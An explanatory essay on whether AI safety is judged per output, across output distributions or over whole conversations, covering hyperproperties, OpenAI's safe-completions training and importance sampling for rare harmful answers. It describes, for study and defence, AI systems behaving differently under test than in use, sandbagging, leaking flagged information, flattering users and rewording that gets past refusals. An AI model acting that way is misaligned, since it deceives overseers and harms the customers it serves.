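# Judging AI Safety by the Single Output, the Distribution of Outputs or the Whole Interaction

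## What it takes to check a safety property

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and much of its practical work consists of checking safety properties. A safety property is something a system must do or must never do, and checking it means examining the system's behaviour to see whether it complies. Some checks need only one answer, while others need a comparison across thousands of answers or the full record of a conversation that lasted weeks.

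Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to text with text. Some are agents, which are language models with tools that let them also open files, send messages or move money. An output, or response, is one answer or action that a model produces for a given input. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The distribution of outputs is all the outputs a model may give for one input or a population of inputs, with their probabilities. A trajectory is the ordered record of all messages, actions and results in a whole interaction. The unit of judgment is the smallest record an examiner needs to tell whether a safety property holds.

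Suppose a bank puts an assistant of this kind on its website. It might tell a customer that the bank has reported him to the police on suspicion of money laundering, which banks in many countries are not allowed to reveal. That one sentence would be enough to break the rule. It might also approve overdrafts more often for one group of customers than for another group with the same finances. No single decision would look wrong, so the bias would show up only in a count of many decisions. Or, over forty messages, it might lead a customer from a question about interest rates to taking out a second mortgage and putting the money in one speculative fund. She could lose her house even if every message was accurate.

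The unit of judgment matters for several kinds of safety work. In monitoring, a person or program reads a system's records to flag or block what is unsafe. A stateless monitor judges only the current request or output, while a stateful one also uses earlier records. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. It is usually scored by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited result. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer classes as harmful. Certification produces a safety certificate, a stated bound on how often or under what conditions a system fails, with the assumptions and confidence behind it. At the bank, a stateless monitor can catch the remark about the police, but it has no access to the approval rates, and it misses the ruinous conversation because each message is harmless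 on its own.

### Properties of a single run

The terms for stating exactly what a check requires come from older work on whether ordinary computer programs are correct. A run of a program is a sequence of states, and a state is everything that matters at one moment. For the bank's assistant, a state might include the conversation so far, the customer files the assistant has opened and the payments it has started. Each new message or action produces the next state.

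*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) deals with programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all, so Lamport wanted proofs instead. He divided correctness into two kinds of claim, each with its own proof technique. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. He later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

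Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally define a property as a set of acceptable runs. A program has the property when every run it can produce belongs to the set. Later writers call this a trace property, "trace" being another word for run. Each run satisfies or violates a trace property on its own, so an examiner can judge it without looking at any other run. A trace property P is a safety property in the formal sense when every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into P. In other words, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The remark about the police fits this definition because no later apology takes the information back, so an examiner can stop reading at that sentence.

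No finite beginning of a run can show that a program violates a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and even a three-year wait doesn't refute it. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) presents a promise of this kind and access control, the rule that nobody performs an operation without the right to do so, as two ordinary trace properties. Banks avoid the problem by setting deadlines. "Every complaint gets an answer within ten working days" is a formal safety property, and a record of eleven working days without an answer refutes it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any trace property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed demand on the assistant can always be split into something it must avoid and something it must get done.

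Liveness is easy to forget in work on AI. A system that does nothing satisfies every formal safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, and an assistant that declines every question comes close to doing nothing. If refusal training aims only to prevent bad outputs, that useless assistant fully meets the aim.

Outside computer science, "safety" has a broader meaning. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) notes that industrial safety requirements can include reaching a target state, meeting a strict deadline or avoiding oscillations, and that aviation standards are often expressed as rates, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours. People who work on AI mostly use the broader meaning. Many of them consider equal treatment of two groups of customers a safety matter, although it is not a safety property in Lamport's sense, or even a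 property of single runs.

### How long the record must be

A run can be any length, so a forty-message conversation and an agent's week of work each count as one run. A property that depends on the whole trajectory can therefore still be a trace property, and often it is a formal safety property as well. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Either action is allowed on its own, so an examiner who sees each step without remembering the earlier ones cannot detect a violation. For the bank, the equivalent rule would be that the assistant sends nothing to an outside address after opening a customer's file.

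Sometimes one more sentence of context is enough to show that an output is harmless. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give the example "They should all be killed", which reads as a threat until one sees the previous sentence, about experiments that someone launched with a bug in them. The same DeepMind team reviewed 17 benchmarks for harmful text and found that they mostly test short passages. A benchmark made of isolated sentences will mark some harmless outputs as harmful, and it cannot include harm that builds up gradually.

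A small experiment with agents compared checking each action alone with keeping track of earlier actions. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was permissible on its own, and only the total could exceed the limit. Without a guard, the agent exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose reduced this only to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total and blocked any action that would exceed the limit reduced it to zero, and blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs. A second agent, built on Google's Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how common the fault is. It does show that checking single actions more strictly is a poor substitute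 for keeping track of earlier ones.

The ruinous conversation at the bank is harder to define as a violation than a running total. The formal definition requires a point after which nothing can put things right, and it isn't obvious which message that is. The customer's signature on the mortgage is a fair candidate, because the assistant could still have warned her until then. But the signature is her act, and the assistant's part in it is spread over the earlier messages. A bank that wants a rule it can check has to specify what counts as a violation. For example, the rule might be that the assistant must not advise a customer who has said she cannot afford a loss to borrow against her home unless it clearly warns her. This rule is a trace property, and to apply it the examiner needs both the message with the advice and the message, perhaps twenty turns earlier, in which she described her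 finances.

Graders who can see the whole record may be tempted to judge with hindsight. The grading instructions of *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, require graders to read the trajectory in order and assess each response only on facts established in the current or earlier turns. If the bank's customer mentions in message 30 that she has lost her job, the advice in message 12 does not become wrong. But message 31 is wrong if it ignores this, even if the same wording would have been fine an hour earlier.

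Checking for some harms requires a record longer than any one conversation. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) reviews research on people who form attachments to chatbots. Some of that research separates the effects of a single turn, several turns and long-term use, and some describes harm as developing gradually while the relationship intensifies. The trajectory for these harms must include every exchange between one person and the system, which is more than most services show to a monitor.

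### How many records to compare

An examiner could read one applicant's entire history with the bank and still not know whether the other group has a lower approval rate. The examiner needs other applicants' records for comparison.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements of this kind. A trace property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. Let S be the set of all runs a system can produce. The system satisfies a trace property P when each run in S is acceptable on its own (S ⊆ P). It satisfies a hyperproperty H when S as a whole is one of the acceptable sets (S ∈ H), so only a hyperproperty can express a relation between runs.

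Their plainest example is a service contract. "The mean response time in each run is less than one second" is a trace property, because a single slow run can violate it. "The mean response time over all runs is less than one second" is a hyperproperty, because enough fast runs can offset a slow one. Checking it therefore requires evidence about the whole set of runs, not just each run in isolation.

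Rauh and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for language models. An instance harm is a single output or interaction that is harmful by itself, such as a slur. A distributional harm appears only across many outputs. For example, a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender, when nothing in the context calls for it, may do harm over many outputs even though a single "he was a doctor" is harmless. Of the 17 benchmarks in their survey, 13 measured distributional harms and four measured instance harms, so researchers on bias were already comparing many outputs in 2022. Red-teaming tends to focus on single outputs. Cohere's *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023) warns that it can excel at finding known individual harms and still miss distributional ones, as one would expect of a method that produces a list of bad answers.

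A model can improve when judged by single outputs but get worse when judged by their distribution. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, gives the example of a rule against stereotypes. Sparrow may obey the rule in every answer and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier research outside dialogue, which found that reducing toxic outputs could make distributional harms worse.

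Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. Restricting the system so that it always outputs the secret bit leaves only runs that were acceptable before, but the output now reveals the secret. Removing runs from a system can't make it violate a trace property it already satisfies, but it can make it violate some hyperproperties. For example, a filter at the bank that only deletes answers will never add a forbidden remark about the police, but it can easily unbalance the approval rates if most of the answers it deletes are approvals for one group.

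A comparison needs at least two runs. In the earlier example, the police report could affect the assistant's answers even if the assistant never mentioned it. Two customers with the same finances each ask to transfer the same sum to the same account, but only one has a police flag on his file. The assistant tells him that the money will arrive in three days and tells the other customer that it will arrive tomorrow. Each reply is ordinary and could be true of an innocent customer, but comparing them shows that the flag affected the answer. A suspect who knows the usual transfer time can infer from the delay that he has been flagged.

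A two-run property, which formal work calls 2-safety, is a hyperproperty whose violation can be shown with just two runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) treats a standard version called observational determinism, which requires any two runs that begin with the same public information to look the same to a public user, whatever the secrets behind them. Taken literally, this is too strict for a bank, since even a login page has to reveal whether the password was right. The remedy is to compare only pairs of runs that also agree on the facts the system may reveal. For the transfers, that would mean comparing pairs of customers who have the same balance and destination account and differ only in the flag.

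Proving a violation can take more than two runs. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) covers the general case, in which every violation can be proved from at most k finite beginnings of runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a secret split into k shares, where a system may reveal some of the shares but must not reveal all of them across all its runs.

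Such a property is easier for a developer to check than for a monitor in the live service. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any k-safety property of a system becomes an ordinary formal safety property when k copies run side by side and are treated as a single run. A developer can start the bank's assistant twice, once with the flag and once without, and compare the two runs. A monitor in the live service observes each customer only once, and Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor confined to single runs can't detect any violation of this type without risking false alarms.

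Randomness makes checking harder. If the assistant's replies vary anyway, a difference between two of them may be due to chance, so the requirement has to be that the two distributions of replies are equal. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows that when the same replies are possible in both conditions, no finite number of runs can prove a difference with certainty. The same is true of a difference in rates. Suppose the assistant approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 equally qualified applicants from another. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in thirty. A bank should act on that evidence, but it does not prove a violation the way one forbidden sentence does.

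### Two questions and their combinations

Output, distribution and trajectory properties differ in how long a record must be before anyone can judge it and in how many records must be compared. These are separate requirements, so the three kinds of property don't form a single scale. Checking the rule about sending data after opening a file requires only one record, but a long one, while checking for equal approval rates requires many records, each of which can be as short as a single decision.

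The wording of a requirement often determines whether it applies to each output or to the distribution of outputs. "The assistant never mentions a police report" is a claim about every run, but each run passes or fails alone, and one bad answer refutes the claim. A thousand good answers do not prove it, and Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm could do so for agents in general. If the requirement is instead "The assistant mentions a police report in fewer than one answer in 100,000", a reader can still recognise each mention on sight, but the requirement is now a property of the distribution, so a single mention does not violate it.

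The rate of unsafe trajectories is the most common requirement that is demanding in both respects. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for safety over many turns, starts from a standard inequality: the probability that a conversation contains at least one unsafe response is at most the sum of the probabilities at each turn. With a risk of one in a thousand per turn, the probability for a fifty-turn conversation is at most 5 percent. If the turns fail independently, it is about 4.9 percent, or roughly one conversation in twenty, even though the model looks excellent turn by turn. If failures cluster in a few conversations, the share of affected conversations is much lower than the sum suggests. Distinguishing the two cases requires a sample of whole conversations.

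Any such sum can also miss harm, because it includes only turns at which a response was unsafe given the conversation so far. If the grader passes every message as reasonable when it comes, the customer who ended in ruin adds nothing to the sum. To estimate how often the bank's assistant harms people this way, someone has to judge a large number of whole conversations.

The table applies both questions to eleven requirements the bank might place on its assistant. Xu classes the requirement about behaviour under test as a two-run property, along with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

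| Requirement on the assistant | Length of each record | Number of records | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tells a customer about a police report | One output | One | The sentence is the breach. |
| Never threatens a customer | One output with the text before it | One | Context decides whether the words are a threat. |
| Sends nothing outside the bank after opening a customer's file | Trajectory | One | Both steps are harmless, and their order is the breach. |
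| Discloses no more in total than the customer agreed to | Trajectory | One | Only a running total shows the excess. |
| Never leads a customer step by step into a ruinous decision | Trajectory, sometimes over several conversations | One | Every message may pass while the sequence does the damage. |
| Eventually answers every complaint | Trajectory with no fixed end | One | This is liveness: the answer may still come. |
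| Gives replies that do not depend on a police flag | Output or trajectory | Two, or many if replies vary at random | The breach is a difference between matched customers. |
| Behaves the same under test as with real customers | Output or trajectory | Two, or many if behaviour varies at random | Good conduct in a test says nothing about conduct elsewhere. |
| Approves equally qualified groups at the same rate | One output per applicant | Many | Each decision is defensible, and the gap is in the counts. |
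| Mentions a police report in fewer than one answer in 100,000 | One output | Many | Mixed case: a slip is visible alone, its frequency is not. |
| Leads fewer than one customer in 10,000 into ruin | Trajectory | Many | Mixed case: each instance takes a whole record, and the rate takes many. |

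## Training on one response at a time: OpenAI's safe-completions

Many of the outputs that developers most want to prevent are like the bank assistant's remark about the police: the text itself is harmful. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous in the wrong hands whatever the surrounding conversation, and an examiner can recognise them without knowing who asked or what the model told anyone else. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a training method based on this idea and used it in its model GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method as a replacement for refusal training, which had focused on the request instead of the answer.

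### Sorting requests by apparent intent

Refusal training rewards a model for fully complying with the requests that policy writers allow and flatly refusing the rest. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Yuan and colleagues think this approach suited the first GPT-4 of 2023, which did not reason before answering. Grading is simple because, once a prompt is labelled, the grader mostly has to check whether the model refused.

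A prompt often does not reveal what the user wants the answer for. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI calls such requests dual-use. A model that can only comply or refuse has to treat all three people alike. Policy writers can ban whole subjects, such as virology, which shuts out students and researchers, or they can let the model answer, which gives dangerous detail to anyone who sounds respectable.

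Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model whose safety training was based on refusals. They gave it two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first was worded like an engineering exercise. In its reasoning, o3 treated it as a design calculation, and it supplied the figures and recommended components. The second began with a blunt demand to be told how to do it. o3 classed this as a request for instructions for an explosive or incendiary device and refused in one line. Neither request stated a purpose, so someone with harmful intent could get the information by using the first wording.

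One hand-picked pair shows why this can happen, but not how often. If a model infers intent from phrasing, the user can change what it infers by rewording the request.

GPT-5 withheld the figures when given the milder wording. It referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed display operator would get less out of that answer than out of o3's. This is a drawback of judging the output, because a detail that is too dangerous to give to some of the people who might be asking is withheld from the others too.

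### Three response modes and one reward

Safe-completion training extends deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification defining which outputs are safe.

In the first, supervised stage, the model learns to imitate examples. The researchers attach the relevant specification to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A separate judge model reads the specification and discards examples with unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the specification from the prompt and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer.

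In deliberative alignment, the attached instruction told the model to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training has three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model fully answers a harmless request.
- **Safe completion:** where the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail.
- **Refusal with redirection:** where the model cannot safely meet any part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something constructive.

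In one training example, a user asks about paying for chewing gum and walking out of the shop with earbuds in a bag. The answer declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, because a model can't be trained to produce safe outputs unless the policy defines them. The test is now whether a response provides "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. If a user asks about car thieves' most effective strategies, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting.

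The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Two reward models, which are models that assign scores, grade each answer between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness score *h* can be high for either of two reasons: the answer does what the user asked, or it serves the user's wider interests through a well-explained refusal and relevant alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

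r = h × s

Both reward models base their scores on the prompt and the final response.

Suppose someone asks the bank's assistant how callers posing as bank staff get customers to read out their one-time passcodes. The person asking may be worried about an elderly parent or may want to try the trick. The table gives invented scores for three possible answers.

| Answer | h | s | r = h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
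| A complete call script, with replies to a suspicious victim's objections | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| An overview of how the callers create urgency, with warning signs and what to do after sharing a code | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The overview earns by far the highest reward. The script and the bare refusal earn almost the same reward, whereas under refusal training the bare refusal could have earned full marks. If the reward were the average of *h* and *s* instead of their product, the script would earn 0.50, as would a perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of zero. With the product, a safety score of zero always means a reward of zero.

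Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but the formula allows a gain in helpfulness to outweigh a small loss of safety. Suppose the assistant adds a few of the phrases that callers use, which raises *h* from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowers *s* from 1.0 to 0.9. The reward rises from 0.8 to 0.855, so the slightly unsafe answer scores higher than the fully safe one. Extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. In practice, the strictness of the training depends on how sharply the safety model reduces the scores of borderline answers.

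### How the models compared

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. For a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one on refusals and the other on safe-completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those were real products, but they differed in safety training, architecture, data and general ability.

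The test used about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Two-thirds were about illicit behaviour and the rest were about hate, sexual content and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times, and an automatic grader marked each answer separately as safe or unsafe. Another grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. It tended to choose the harsher label, so some of the "malicious" prompts were arguably dual-use. Helpfulness was scored from 1 to 4 and counted only for safe answers.

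| Type of prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | Helpfulness, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 percentage points | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | Gain of 10 percentage points | Gain |

The controlled pair is the better evidence about the training method, and its overall safety gain is confined to dual-use prompts. The theory predicts a gain there because intent is hardest to read on those prompts. The controlled pair shows nothing close to GPT-5's ten-point gain on malicious prompts, and the safe-completion version did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, which may be right, but GPT-5's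 other improvements could also explain the difference.

The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how helpfulness is scored. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that educates the user about safety scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives scores 3. A model that has learned to explain its refusals will therefore gain a point or more without revealing anything it used to withhold. This is a real but modest improvement for a user whose innocent question looked suspicious.

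In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were also less harmful, as rated by another grader working without OpenAI's policy. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages measure how severe the failures were, not how often they occurred. In the controlled pair, the two versions were equally safe on the biology prompts, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

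OpenAI wrote the policy, the reward and the automatic graders, so outsiders' judgments matter a good deal. Yuan and colleagues recruited reviewers, who were not shown the policy, to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal version's in 30 percent. The share of answers they called clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion version than for the refusal version, and it fell by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking.

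Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had already described a similar approach in its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferring responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. By October 2025 the idea was part of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, which mentions categories of instruction "that require refusal or safe completion".

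*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) produces similar behaviour without retraining. The method changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it generates text. When those numbers resemble the pattern that normally precedes a refusal, the method pushes the model towards refusing at the start of the answer and increasingly towards explanation and safe alternatives as the answer goes on. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, this gave more constructive responses to harmful requests and preserved performance on harmless ones. Kwon and colleagues also measure leakage, their term for when the model refuses but then offers an unsafe alternative, which can't happen with a bare refusal.

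### The case for judging one answer at a time

The most practical advantage of judging each response separately is timing. The bank can briefly hold a reply, check it and, if necessary, block it before the customer reads any of it. If the bank waits to judge the whole conversation, the customer will already have read every reply and may have signed the mortgage.

Checking one answer also takes little work, because the grader needs only a prompt and a reply. The bank doesn't have to store or search months of conversations. Customers who don't want their history searched for signs of bad intent may see that as a benefit in itself.

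During training, scoring each reply separately gives the model a much more direct signal about what to change. If graders gave the ruinous mortgage conversation a single bad mark at the end, the training procedure would have to divide the blame among some twenty replies, most of them accurate and several of them useful. Separate scores are also easier for people to understand, because a reviewer can point to the offending sentence and the rule it breaks, and a developer who disagrees knows what to dispute.

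Per-answer rules also limit what a whole conversation can contain. If the assistant never gives an answer containing a passcode-theft script, then no single message in any conversation contains one, however long the conversation runs and however many accounts the fraudster opens. This holds however users behave. Lying about their purpose doesn't help them either, because honest and dishonest users get the same overview. For information that is dangerous in itself, examining a longer record seems to add only cost and delay.

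### Where context comes back in

OpenAI's policy takes some account of intent. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a high-level answer that the policy would otherwise allow. In the bank example, the overview of passcode fraud is correctly given its 0.80 when the user states no purpose, but the same overview would break the policy if the user had just said that he wants to rob his grandmother. The verdict therefore depends on both the answer and the text before it.

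It is less clear how much of that text should count. The automatic graders in the evaluation receive a conversation, but they are instructed to judge the intent of the last user message and the helpfulness of the last response. The helpfulness grader must not grade the conversation as a whole. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether to count a remark from thirty messages earlier if the user has been polite since.

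OpenAI has since asked its models to make more use of earlier context. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the document on 29 October 2026, with more emphasis on judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and a new subsection covers the use of past conversations and memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes two of its examples. An agent that pays invoices automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed. When drafting a message to a user's colleagues, the model must not reveal the pregnancy she mentioned earlier.

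The payment and the sentence about the pregnancy could both be fine in other circumstances, so a grader has to know the background. But the grader can still judge a single action or draft before it goes out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of the new examples are poor guides to difficult cases because their answers are obvious. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods.

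Even with more background, the grader would still score each answer without seeing the turns that follow it. Suppose the user who received the overview asks for an example of an urgent-sounding message, then for typical objections from victims, then for the replies that callers find most effective. A grader that sees the whole conversation might recognise that the last answer completes the script and give it a low score. The earlier answers would keep their high rewards, because the formula has no term for what an answer leads to. If no single reply completes the harm, as in the mortgage example, every reply might score well. Experiments would be needed to show whether safe-completion training nevertheless carries over to long conversations.

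The reward for an answer also does not depend on the model's other answers. If the assistant gives one group of customers a full overview that scores 0.80 and another group a thin one that scores 0.50, training will tend to improve the thin answers, but nothing penalises the gap itself. Rare failures barely change the average reward. A model that gives 9,999 answers scoring 0.80 and one scoring zero has an average reward of 0.79992. Removing the bad answer would raise the average by only 0.00008, even if that answer contained the complete script.

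## Rare harmful answers and repeated sampling

An ordinary safety test will probably miss a harmful answer that turns up once in 10,000 answers. Most tests ask a model each question once or a few times and record whether it refused. Even when the tester sees a refusal, a few of the model's other possible answers may be harmful.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a question's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly generated answer to it shows the behaviour under test. Suppose a user asks the bank's assistant for a passcode-theft script, and the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, as they would if the probability were 1 in 100 or zero. If the tester does get a script, that one answer shows that the model can fail, but not how often it does.

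### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per question. They gave five small open models, whose weights anyone can download, 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They used no jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and then 10,000 times with random sampling. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

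| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the count rose from five questions to about 232. A question counts if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so this does not mean the model usually gives harmful answers to those 232. In one published example, the model declines to explain how to make a fake passport, but in another sample it notes that this is illegal and then offers general steps "for educational purposes".

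Part of the jump comes from the switch to random sampling, because the greedy answer of a safety-trained model is nearly always a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from five runs 98.7 percent of the time under greedy decoding, but only 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0, the setting that Angell and colleagues used. Temperature controls how random the text is, and greedy decoding corresponds to zero. Five runs are far too few to detect a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

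Greedy decoding doesn't make a model safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports failures in about 5.5 percent of answers at temperature 0 and 7.6 percent at temperature 1.0. Broadwater then compared four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts. The models looked similar with three or fewer answers per prompt, but more answers revealed substantial differences.

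With this many samples, the judge's own mistakes matter. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag about 63 percent of the questions even if every answer were harmless. Its error rate is probably lower, because it evaluated 10,000 Olmo-3-7B answers to each question and flagged none for 82 percent of the questions. But other models word their refusals differently, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models are fallible.

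The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per question, it gave them to more. This happens when one model fails fairly often on a few questions and the other fails very rarely on many. A bank choosing between the two would need to know roughly how often people will ask such questions.

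### Estimating a rare rate by importance sampling

Brute-force sampling requires a judge to read more than three million answers per model if each of 313 questions is sampled 10,000 times. The result can still be imprecise. If 10 answers out of 10,000 are harmful, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a long-established statistical technique for rare events. They sample from a version of the same model that refuses less often, and then correct for having done so:

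1. Generate *k* answers from the less safe version.
2. Have the judge mark each answer *xᵢ* as harmful (1) or harmless (0).
3. For each harmful answer, calculate *p(xᵢ)*, the probability that the original model would produce exactly that text, and *q(xᵢ)*, the probability that the less safe version would. Each is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens.
4. Weight the answer by *p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)*, count harmless answers as zero, and take the average.

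In one line:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × harm(xᵢ)

The weight corrects for how much more often the less safe version writes a text than the original does. If it is 500 times as likely to write a particular text, each appearance of that text counts for only 1/500.

Suppose the bank's assistant could respond to the request for a passcode-theft script in only three ways. (A real model has an astronomical number of possible answers, but the calculation is the same.)

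| Answer | Probability in the original, p | Probability in the less safe version, q | Weight, p/q | Expected count in 1,000 samples from the less safe version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full script | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 200 |
| Partial script | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.70 | Counts as zero | 700 |

The true rate of harmful answers is 0.00008 + 0.00002 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The expected counts give the same rate, (200 × 0.0004 + 100 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.0001. Chance variation in the counts has little effect on the estimate. For example, 212 full scripts and 93 partial ones would give 0.000103. By contrast, about 90 percent of the time, 1,000 samples from the original assistant would contain no harmful answer, and the tester would estimate the rate as zero.

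The less safe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into those of the less safe version. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. To keep individual estimates close to the true value, they tried different settings for the less safe version on a tenth of the questions and chose the one with the lowest expected variation. A version that is too unsafe would write harmful texts that the original would almost never write, and these are of little use for estimating the original's behavior.

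In tests by Angell and colleagues, the estimates generally matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users by agreeing with them or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling with the same number of samples, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

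### How the estimate can go wrong

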